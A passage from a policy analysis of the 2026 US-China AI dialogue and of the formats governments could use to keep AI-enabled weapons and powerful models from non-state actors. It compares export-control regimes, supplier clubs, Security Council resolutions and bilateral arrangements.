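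President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's brief announcement did not mention non-state actors, who had been central to Bessent's description in May.

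An incident channel could still help against non-state actors. If an American company learned that a criminal group had stolen a powerful model and was running it on servers in China, officials could ask for help within hours. But that depends on who staffs the channel and what each government does after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain either. A warning also doesn't stop anyone from acquiring a model in the first place.

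In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help a control regime, but they would not commit either country to withhold a model that failed.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that the two sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Neither result restricts what a terrorist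 group can obtain.

Neither government appears to have announced the separate round of talks due in November, and it is unclear whether it took place. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the two countries should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next round. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' meeting as the round. The two governments had no public agreement on access by non-state actors by early December. The presidents next planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of that month.

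American statements about regulation make a broad agreement less likely. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips.

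The administration is more willing to restrict foreigners than American companies. It might accept an access regime it could present as export control or counter-terrorism, but the regime would also have to require American companies to check their customers and secure their models. The government's order to Anthropic in June shows that it will sometimes intervene, though it acted alone and lifted the order within three weeks.

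China would also have doubts about the terms. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a promise to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would disrupt their business more than their American rivals', unless the agreement also set strict rules for hosted models. China might reasonably ask for better access to American chips in return, the subject the negotiators left out in September.

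A narrow agreement is easier to imagine. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued before the May visit that a sweeping framework was unrealistic, but that the two countries could cooperate on specific shared risks, such as non-state actors gaining the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks. The two governments could, for example, agree to test models for help with biological weapons and to delay publishing the weights of any that failed. Neither would have to reveal how its army uses AI.

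### Four possible formats

Governments could add AI items to existing regimes, create a new group of suppliers, ask the Security Council for a binding resolution, or build on an agreement between the United States and China. The speeds in this table are rough judgements based on earlier cases.

| Format | Membership | Speed | Legal force | Coverage of key suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to existing regimes | 42 states in Wassenaar, 35 in the MTCR | One to several years, if nobody objects | Political commitment, applied through national law | United States, Russia, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not China, Israel or Iran |
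| New supplier club | Whoever the founders invite | One to four years | Political commitment, applied through national law | Poor for drones unless China joins |
| Security Council resolution | All 193 UN members | Weeks after a major attack, otherwise months or years | Binding | Everyone on paper, including Iran |
| US-China arrangement that others join | Two states at first | Months, if both want it | Probably a political commitment | DJI and most leading AI models, but few military drone makers outside the two countries |

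Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each member had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, two states would both accept it 96% of the time, all 42 Wassenaar members 43% of the time, and all 128 CCW parties only 8% of the time. The 98% is hypothetical, and real governments don't decide independently because they follow their allies. But a country that expects to lose from a rule is far more likely to block it than the 2% assumed here.

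The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, and Russia would probably be the member to block a new control on autonomy modules. Its arms industry uses smuggled Western electronics, so the control could make its supplies harder to get. Western officials have accused Russia of blocking many additions to the control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It doesn't block everything, since members agreed on changes to the list in December 2025, and it might accept a rule against selling finished weapons to non-state buyers. Russia is also a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which also decides by consensus.

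States can bypass the Russian veto by coordinating export controls outside the formal Wassenaar process. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived licences for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A group of allies could do the same with autonomy modules. Their control list would come into force faster than one agreed through Wassenaar, but it would cover only the countries that adopted it.

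The Australia Group could add chemical and biological AI tools to its control lists without Russia's agreement, because Russia isn't a member. China isn't a member either, so a Chinese company could still publish a similar tool unless China adopted the same rule in its own law.

Governments can form export-control groups fairly quickly when they share a fear. The Australia Group first met in June 1985, a little over a year after UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its founders included the United States and the Soviet Union. Rivals can therefore run export controls together when neither wants a third party to have the weapon.

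Membership of an AI club would be harder to settle. A club of the United States and its allies could start soon, but would not cover the Chinese drone maker DJI. If the founders invited China, Ukraine might hesitate to share intelligence about diverted parts, because it has accused Chinese companies of supplying parts for Russian weapons. Türkiye and Israel would also want to know whether joining would cost them sales to governments. A club could begin with a common rule on finished weapons and a short list of modules, and members could share intelligence only with those they trust.

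The Security Council has the greatest legal reach and can act quickly after a shock. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373. It adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months after President George W. Bush called for it in September 2003. These cases suggest that, if the major powers want the same thing, Nicolini is too pessimistic in expecting agreement to take years. But the major powers now agree less often. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

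A Security Council resolution would have to avoid naming the groups that permanent members support, or at least let each government keep its own view of them. The Council could require all states to criminalise the supply of AI-enabled weapons to non-state actors without listing every part. That would legally bind Iran but would not make it comply, just as the arms embargo on the Houthis has not. It would also revive the fairness objection in another form. When the Council debated Resolution 1540, India and other states questioned whether 15 governments should make laws for everybody else.

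An arrangement between the US and China would cover the most important suppliers with the fewest signatories. The two countries could agree on tests for powerful models and customer checks for bulk drone sales, then invite others to adopt the same rules. They would have considerable influence over companies that need American chips or Chinese drone parts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed similarly extending the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then bringing it into the UN. But countries that had no part in writing the rules might see the arrangement as the kind of closed club that Cai opposes, and a later president could abandon a commitment that no legislature had approved.

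Governments could also combine these formats, but no combination would do much about ordinary drones without Chinese participation.

Several of the older regimes followed shocks that gave governments a reason to pay for measures they had, in some cases, already discussed. No AI-enabled attack by a non-state actor has yet had a similar effect. If governments wait for such an attack, they may agree quickly afterwards, but by then militaries would hold the large stocks that Choussat warns about.
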